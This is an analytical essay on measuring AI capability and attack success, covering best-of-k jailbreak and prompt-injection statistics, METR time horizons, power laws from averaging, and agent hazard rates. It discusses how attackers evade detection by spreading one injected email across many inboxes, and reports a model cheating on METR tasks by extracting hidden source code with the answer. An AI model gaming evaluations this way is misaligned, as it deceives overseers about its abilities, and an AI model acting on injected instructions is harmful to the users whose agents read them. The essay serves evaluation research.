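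Counting broken scenarios has the opposite effect, because more attempts can only raise the count. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. We would need to compare the two at the same number of attempts to know whether GPT-Red is more skilful or only made more attempts.

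For one of its other searches, OpenAI reports computing time. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. GPU hours are a sensible measure of an automated attacker's effort, but you can't convert them into a number of attempts without knowing how much GPU time each attempt took.

### How many attempts a real attacker gets

The main argument for the any-success rule is that attackers can retry and need to succeed only once, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

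Attackers can also recognise success more easily than most users can recognise a correct answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each request, an automatic scorer picked out a successful one nearly as well as the judge could. This evidence is limited because the scorer checks for compliance, not accuracy. Someone who wants working instructions for a dangerous procedure may get 49 compliant answers and be unable to tell which, if any, is right.

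However, Anthropic calls its own tests with 200 attempts deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system. Repeated attempts also make real attackers more likely to be detected.

Detection can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account permanently closed. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%, compared with 98% for 392 undetected attempts. Llama 2 has no such protection, because anyone can download it and run it privately. A best-of-392 score is therefore realistic for Llama 2, but Huang's comparison was flawed because it gave only one of the attacks 392 attempts.

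An attacker using prompt injection can also avoid detection by sending one email to a thousand inboxes instead of attacking one inbox a thousand times. If the hidden instruction has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each agent that reads it, the attacker would get one victim on average and has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Each victim's security team would see only one attempt.

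## Time horizons and the choice of success threshold

The scores in the previous sections measure how often a model succeeds on a set of tasks. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

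METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

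### From attempts to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and the group's research notes describe the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
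2. Each AI model, running in software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR sorts similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−s × log2(h/t))). Here t is the human time for the task, and h and s are numbers fitted to the model's results. The slope s shows how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles.
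5. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, but the first has a slope of 0.6 and the second a slope of 1.2. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives the number of times the 50% horizon must be halved to reach the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. That is about 2.3 halvings for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

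| Success threshold | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50% | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 20% | 9.9 hours | 4.5 hours |

These models look equal if you compare only their 50% horizons, but the one with the steeper success curve is better for unsupervised work on shorter tasks, and the one with the flatter curve is better for long tasks where an occasional success is enough.

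### Common misreadings

Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the measure's main developers, published a list of corrections in January 2026. The horizon is the amount of human labour a task would need. The best-known mistake is to read it as how long an AI can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are usually much faster than people.

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for METR's tasks, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

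Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean a model can be trusted with every task shorter than that, though people read it that way. The 50% is also an average over unlike tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

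The estimates are also much less precise than reporting them to the minute implies. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa has "no idea" whether the true value is nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Higher thresholds don't solve the problem. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the 80% horizon depends on results across all the tasks, not just the easier ones. If a model gets better at tasks it rarely completes, the curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

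### How far the modelling choices move the result

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own calculation. A penalty term had been making the fitted curves slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12. Alexander Barry, writing for METR, then changed other parts of the analysis to see which ones mattered. The effects were largest for the strongest models:

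| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve shape | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Small |
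| Dropping the family weights, or the shortest tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures worsen the fit sharply, and the fitted slope becomes flatter as a result. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length than a steeper one would, and to 50% at a longer task length. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so little data on long tasks is available to correct this.

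Barry demonstrated the effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Someone who compared only the 50% horizons would conclude that the model had got worse.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which makes a model that passes those tasks look stronger than it is.

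Barry also tried giving every model the same slope, and this version predicted results on unseen task families better than any other. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the choice of threshold cannot change their ranking. Two real models could in principle differ in the way the two imaginary models above do, but METR's data give little reason to trust such a difference.

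Nearly all these variations stay within METR's published confidence intervals. The intervals are wide because they allow for a different selection of tasks, which could often double or halve a horizon. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, so a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when the public tasks were removed, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. It had done far better on these than Opus 4.5, and the improvement seems real, since Anthropic said it had not trained on them and Barry found no sign of memorised answers.

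In 2025, when the strongest models had horizons of one to four hours, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in that range and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar topics, even without meaning to.

### A typical task or a random one

An "80% horizon" can mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The tasks differ so much that one a standard deviation harder than average is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

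The model with the steeper curve, for example, has an 80% chance of success on a typical 54-minute task. Suppose that half of all 54-minute tasks are as hard as typical tasks 4.7 times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks 4.7 times shorter. The model then succeeds on 22% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, for an average of 60%. The average falls below 80% because the success rate can drop much further on the hard tasks than it can rise on the easy ones. With the same spread in difficulty, the average reaches 80% only when tasks are about 20 minutes long. At a 50% threshold, the gains and losses cancel out, so both definitions give the same horizon.

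Moss found a larger gap in the real data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. In the updated analysis, Moss concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because they describe a typical task.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. The fit includes every attempt at every task of a given length, so the hard tasks have already flattened the curve. Moss accepted this criticism of how the analysis had described METR's method, but did not accept that METR's curve could replace explicitly averaging over hard and easy tasks. Barry had also built a model that uses the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Part of the disagreement may come from tasks without measured human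 times, which Barry handled separately. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, the task looks unusually hard for its length.

The random-task definition is the right one for predicting how often an agent will succeed on the next task of a given length. But of two analysts who used it, one got a higher figure than METR's and the other a lower one, so an 80% horizon in minutes deserves much less trust than a 50% one.

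### Comparing models with people

METR's human participants often failed too, especially on longer tasks. Their fitted success rate is 50% for 98-minute tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 blog post, therefore argues for defining a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than these people, instead of requiring 50% success at every length. This horizon is where the model's and humans' success curves cross. For GPT-5 it is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon.

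This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It grew faster because the models' slopes were approaching the human slope, and nearly parallel lines cross very far away. The human slope is 0.38 per doubling of task length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of 0.58, and its curve crosses the human curve at 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, and its curve crosses at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns readers not to take this number literally.

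The main objection is that the human results are weak. METR says its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and Kwa adds that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The post tests this by assuming that better-motivated people would succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks. This assumption shrinks Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes, and reverses its ranking with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 39.4 minutes.

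The post's forecast of when AI would beat people at tasks of every length moves only from September to December 2026 under the stronger baseline. But that forecast comes from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the statistical case for the hyperbola depends on which models the analysis includes. METR's data don't measure human performance well enough to support a doubling time of 1.9 months as a fact about AI, though people are a sensible standard of comparison.

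### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models to check whether the two steps are equally difficult for AI. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

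The curve was close to a straight line overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3, so a model needed a much smaller gain in ability to move its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curves predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures tested, although the margin of error was wide for most individual models. Estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

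They also estimated a general ability score for each model from its performance on every task. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's number may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where it poorly estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest current tasks, in which case a sudden jump in the horizon might reflect only a small improvement.

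### The trend is firmer than the levels

None of this overturns the finding that horizons at a fixed threshold have grown exponentially on METR's kind of task, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves change much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refits 18 models with curves that have no fixed shape and finds a doubling time of about four months at both 50% and 80%.

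The trend is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line without tilting it. If all of METR's 80% horizons were ten times too high, as Moss argues, models would reach each horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about 13 months, close to Moss's estimate of a year at most.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and there is less evidence about errors of this kind. When METR (2026) released the current task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. If the estimates for the rest are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger participants may also have taken on the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can yet test. The doubling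 time also depends on the period, and was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about four months more recently. METR found it somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks as well. Other researchers interpret the same results as showing a constant hazard rate, which is a claim about how success rates fall with task length, not about the trend over time.

Forecasts based on time horizons are the least secure. Moss fitted four growth paths, from one that levels off to one that keeps accelerating. They matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa objected that some of them would not fit the older AI models, but when Moss added those models, all four paths still fitted about equally well. Kwa himself notes that in one well-known forecast, changing only the assumed rate of acceleration can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

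### The horizons of 2026

By May 2026 METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts, which it had to decide before choosing a success threshold or fitting a curve.

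In November, METR published a new version of the chart with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also covers work that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

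*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. Naam used another capability index to estimate METR-style 80% horizons for the companies' models. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

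METR's own warnings about the choice of tasks would lead one to expect a gap in level. The slower growth is a more serious challenge because it suggests that the exponential trend may not carry over to ordinary research work, though four months at one company is a short record. The 80% threshold may also exaggerate the gap. Critics of Naam's comparison suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of them were, a model that completed every other task, including those that take a person a week, would succeed on only 75% and have an 80% horizon of zero.

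## Averaging over unlike tasks and the laws that result

Adding impossible tasks to a test lowers a model's average success rate. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can also produce a curve that follows a rule none of the separate tasks follow.

Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of success per attempt on half its tasks and a 0.01 chance on the other half. It keeps trying each task until it succeeds.

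| Attempts so far | Share of tasks still unsolved | Chance that the next attempt solves one of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 0.745 | 17.4% |
| 10 | 0.453 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.183 | 1.0% |

The model's chance of solving each task never changes, though someone who saw only this table might think the model was running out of ideas. It solves nearly all the easy tasks within a few attempts, and after that only the hard ones are left.

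On a single task with success rate p, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same number. With only two kinds of task, the average failure rate also eventually falls exponentially, at the rate of the hard tasks. But if there are always some even harder tasks, the average never settles into an exponential. For example, if the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. This is a power law, in which doubling the number of attempts always divides the failure rate by about the same number (here, two).

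### Power laws from repeated sampling

In 2024, two teams measured how often models succeed when given thousands of attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models mathematics and programming problems, and John Hughes and colleagues tried to jailbreak models. Both found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts was roughly a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Once most tasks are solved, this logarithm is almost the same as the failure rate (0.01005 compared with 0.01 when 99% of tasks are solved), so the failure rate fell roughly as a power law.

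Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the power law is puzzling, because the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. They checked this with the two teams' data. The mathematics data covered the Pythia models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the jailbreaking data covered Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The negative log of the success rate did fall exponentially on each problem or prompt, and the power law appeared only when the success rates were averaged.

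They then proved two theorems that connect the power law to the distribution of p_i, the per-task success rates:

- If the density of success rates near zero is approximately C × p^(b−1), then for large k the negative log of average success approaches C × Γ(b) × k^(−b). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.
- If the negative log of average success approaches A × k^(−b), then under mild conditions the density near zero must be approximately (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1).

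In the example with evenly spread success rates, C and b are both 1, so the first theorem gives 1/k, which is almost the same as 1/(k + 1) when k is large.

A short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) helps explain why only the density of success rates near zero matters. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any task with a success rate far above 1/k and failed any task with a rate far below it. The share of unsolved tasks is therefore close to the share with success rates below about 1/k. If the density at success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). A small b means many tasks are nearly impossible. If b is 0.5, for instance, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts.

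Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attack failures falling faster than any power law even though individual prompts behaved as expected. Attackers broke the model on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no heavy tail of extremely resistant prompts to slow the average decline. This supports the explanation, which accounts for both the power law and the exception.

The exponent b therefore describes a model together with a list of tasks. If testers kept the same model but dropped every prompt on which attacks succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, the average failure rate after 10,000 attempts would be below 0.005%, however slowly it had fallen before. Any finite list has a hardest task, so a power law measured on 128 problems can only hold over a limited range of k. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such laws are common partly because benchmark designers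 choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

The average can also mislead someone who is worried about one particular request. If an attack on that request has a 1% chance of working, every 69 further attempts halve the chance that the attacker has still failed. Under the 1/(k + 1) law, an attacker who has made 1,000 attempts would need about 1,000 more to halve the average failure rate. A developer who concluded from that average that further attempts stop helping the attacker would underestimate the risk of the attack working on the request with the 1% rate.

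### Group learning curves

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1956, when William Estes warned that the same average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* gives the example of people who each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so that the group seems to learn gradually. Averaging can also create a power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 learners in 24 experiments, in which an exponential curve fitted more than 80% of individual cases better, but a power law fitted the averaged data better. In a study of surgical knot-tying, *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, most trainees' curves had a single phase, but a two-phase model fitted the group curves better. Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 individual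 curves in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* and found that several power laws joined together fitted better than one, often with a brief drop in performance at the joins. Fitting individual curves also has risks, which Estes and Maddox (2005) weighed against those of averaging in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*.

### The half-life of an AI agent

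A similar dispute has arisen over METR's time-horizon data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of why agents succeed less often on longer tasks: they have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time.

A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

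Ord took this as indirect evidence about why agents fail. If a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole, the hazard rate is constant. This would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would have reduced it to 0.4% (Ord prints 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives). This may be because people correct their errors or because the data mixed people of different ability. Ord warned in a footnote that similar mixing could affect the results for AI agents, because some tasks may be riskier per minute than others.

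Gus Hamilton later fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the timescale and κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

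The choice of curve matters a great deal for very reliable work. These three curves all have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 23% |

Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. This is another reason to distrust 99% horizons.

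### Why one curve cannot show what happens within a task

METR's curve compares different tasks, each with its own length, so it can flatten as if an agent's hazard fell while it worked through a task, even when the hazard is constant within every task. This happens if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Agents mostly fail the risky tasks when they are long, so the successes on long tasks come mainly from the safer ones.

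*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this effect is large enough to explain Hamilton's result. In data simulated with a constant hazard within each task but a wide spread of difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, even lower than the typical value for real agents. The paper also proves that any of METR's logistic curves could come from tasks with constant hazards, provided the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. A steeper curve can rule out a constant or steadily falling hazard in this model, but no logistic or Weibull curve can rule out a rising hazard, however precisely METR measures the curve.

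Moss had already found that METR tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. Zhao cites further evidence from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that when a model tried a METR task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

Repeated runs can also help determine whether the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent attempts a one-hour task twice, and we measure how often both runs succeed. If the hazard is constant, the two runs carry the same total risk as a single two-hour run. If it falls steadily, they carry more risk, because the agent goes through the dangerous beginning twice, and a single task would have to be longer than two hours to match them. If it rises steadily, they carry less risk, because neither run reaches the dangerous late stage, and a single task shorter than two hours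 would match them.

Both runs face the same task, so this comparison still works after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao gives an example in which falling, constant and rising hazards produce the same horizon curve. At the 50% horizon, the two runs would both succeed 33% of the time with the falling hazard, 36% with the constant one and 43% with the rising one.

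### What the repeated runs show

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public sets of results, which contain about 41,600 runs on 170 tasks and 24,000 runs on 228 tasks. The two sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

For the strongest models, the results pointed towards a rising hazard. Five models in the first set had horizons of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For these models, two runs carried the same risk as one task only 1.2 to 1.35 times as long, and all five intervals stayed below 2, the ratio expected under a constant hazard. These estimates compare runs from different batches, in case runs launched together shared a technical problem. In the second set, five of the ten strongest models had enough data for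 this comparison, and three of those had intervals below 2.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who compared single runs with sets of four. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

These findings depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

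- Runs of the same task are independent. If something made them succeed or fail together, double successes would be more common, and the hazard would wrongly seem to rise. Zhao's check for this would usually miss a modest correlation.
- Tasks have the same spread of difficulty at every length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun don't distort the sample.
- The curve for single runs really has the logistic shape.
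- A long task is like a short one that continues. An agent halfway through a two-hour task has faced the same risks as one finishing a one-hour task.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. METR observes each task at only one length, and a two-hour programming problem may be harder from its first minute than a one-hour problem. If difficulty grows faster than human time, Zhao's method would give the same result even if the agent never becomes more likely to fail as it works.

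The source of the human times also affects the result. In the second set, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 2 when all tasks and all pairs of runs counted, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Random errors in the recorded times would normally hide a rising hazard instead of creating one, so they don't easily explain this. For now, the repeated runs remove the case for saying that hazards decline within tasks, but they fall well short of proving that hazards rise.

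### Looking inside the runs

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) looked for changes in reliability more directly by comparing ten models on short and long tasks. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. A constant hazard would predict 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%, which the paper attributes to errors that persist once an agent has made them. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% that a constant hazard would predict. The apparent pattern therefore reverses depending on whether one looks at this model or the average, though averaging over models of different ability can itself slow the decline. The short and long tasks also differed in more than length, which is a problem for METR's curve too.

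An agent could become less reliable by copying its own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text it reads before each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates come from classifying failures by hand, and the paper says that judging whether a step is correct is subjective.

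*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tracked errors step by step in long controlled runs. On one part of the task, the error rate rose from about 0.1% per step before step 200 to more than 1% afterwards, on both of the machines tested. This count included only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so the models weren't copying their mistakes. A mixture of reliable and unreliable runs wouldn't explain the rise either, because the unreliable runs would tend to drop out of the count early, which would lower the error rate. But there were only five late errors on each machine, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

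*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It used an AI model to read 95 failed runs and find the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, but this doesn't establish that the beginning is the most dangerous part, because looking for the earliest fault favours early ones. If each run had three or four serious faults at random times, the first would typically come 16% to 21% of the way through, even if the hazard stayed constant. Failed runs can also continue long after the fault, which makes it fall earlier as a share of the run. In one example, an agent that had sent its question to the wrong colleague spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

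A better experiment would give agents the same task cut off at several lengths, and run each version many times. Zhao recommends this, along with deliberately inserting errors to see whether agents recover. If the results showed that the hazard falls as a task goes on, supervisors should concentrate on the start. If it rises, they might do better to divide the task up and start a fresh agent for each part.

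### Forecasting with a mixture

A mixture law can be wrong about every task and still make good predictions. In the example at the start of this section, someone who doesn't know whether a task is easy or hard should give the eleventh attempt only about a 1% chance of success after ten failures. The failures are strong evidence that the task is one of the hard ones, which is a sensible reason to try something else even though the model hasn't got worse.

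Researchers can also use the law to forecast results on the same mix of tasks with more attempts. The usual method fits a straight line to the early results on logarithmic scales and extends it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of success rates and calculated the average from that. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method cut the relative error about tenfold, or matched the usual method's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. On the real data, whose true exponent is unknown, the two methods broadly agreed when they could use every sample.

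Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, ran a harder test in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They used small samples of real attempts to predict success rates for up to 1,000 attempts, then checked the predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. The method from February consistently underestimated success at large k because it gave too much weight to very hard problems. The most accurate forecasts came from fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes, while making more attempts at the hardest problems. These forecasts assume each attempt starts fresh, so they don't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

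Having only a few attempts per task also limits what any such method can estimate. Suppose a model tries each task three times, and equal shares of the tasks end with zero, one, two and three successes. Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 would produce exactly this pattern, but so would a test in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.211 and the other half 0.789. The average chance that 100 attempts at a task all fail would be about 1% in the first case and one in 40 billion in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take more attempts per task, because adding tasks with three attempts each would produce the same pattern in both.

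Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the same problem arises for any fixed number of attempts, apart from some special cases. They also found that, in Brown's public data with 16 attempts per task, the possible failure rates after 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for the two sets of MATH results. A forecast from a few attempts therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution, and a power law that seems to come from the data may come from that assumption.

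Even a perfect forecast holds only for the same mix of tasks. If 90% of the tasks in the opening example were easy, instead of half, the failure rate after ten attempts would be 9% instead of 45%. Other people can recalculate the average for the mix they expect to face if evaluators publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, but not if they publish only an exponent or a half-life.

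## Squared, absolute and all-or-nothing error in claims about how models fail

Most of the scores so far count successes. An evaluator can also measure how far a model's answers are from the correct one, and then has to choose how heavily to penalize each miss. A miss of 10 gets a penalty of 100 under squared error, 10 under absolute error, and 1 under all-or-nothing error, which penalizes every miss equally.

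The choice even affects what counts as the model's typical answer. Suppose a model estimates the same quantity ten times, answering 0 nine times and 100 once. Here are two candidates for a single number to stand for all ten answers:

| Number | Average squared distance to the answers | Average absolute distance | Share of answers that differ from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median and the most common answer) | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
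| 10 (the mean) | 900 | 18 | 100% |

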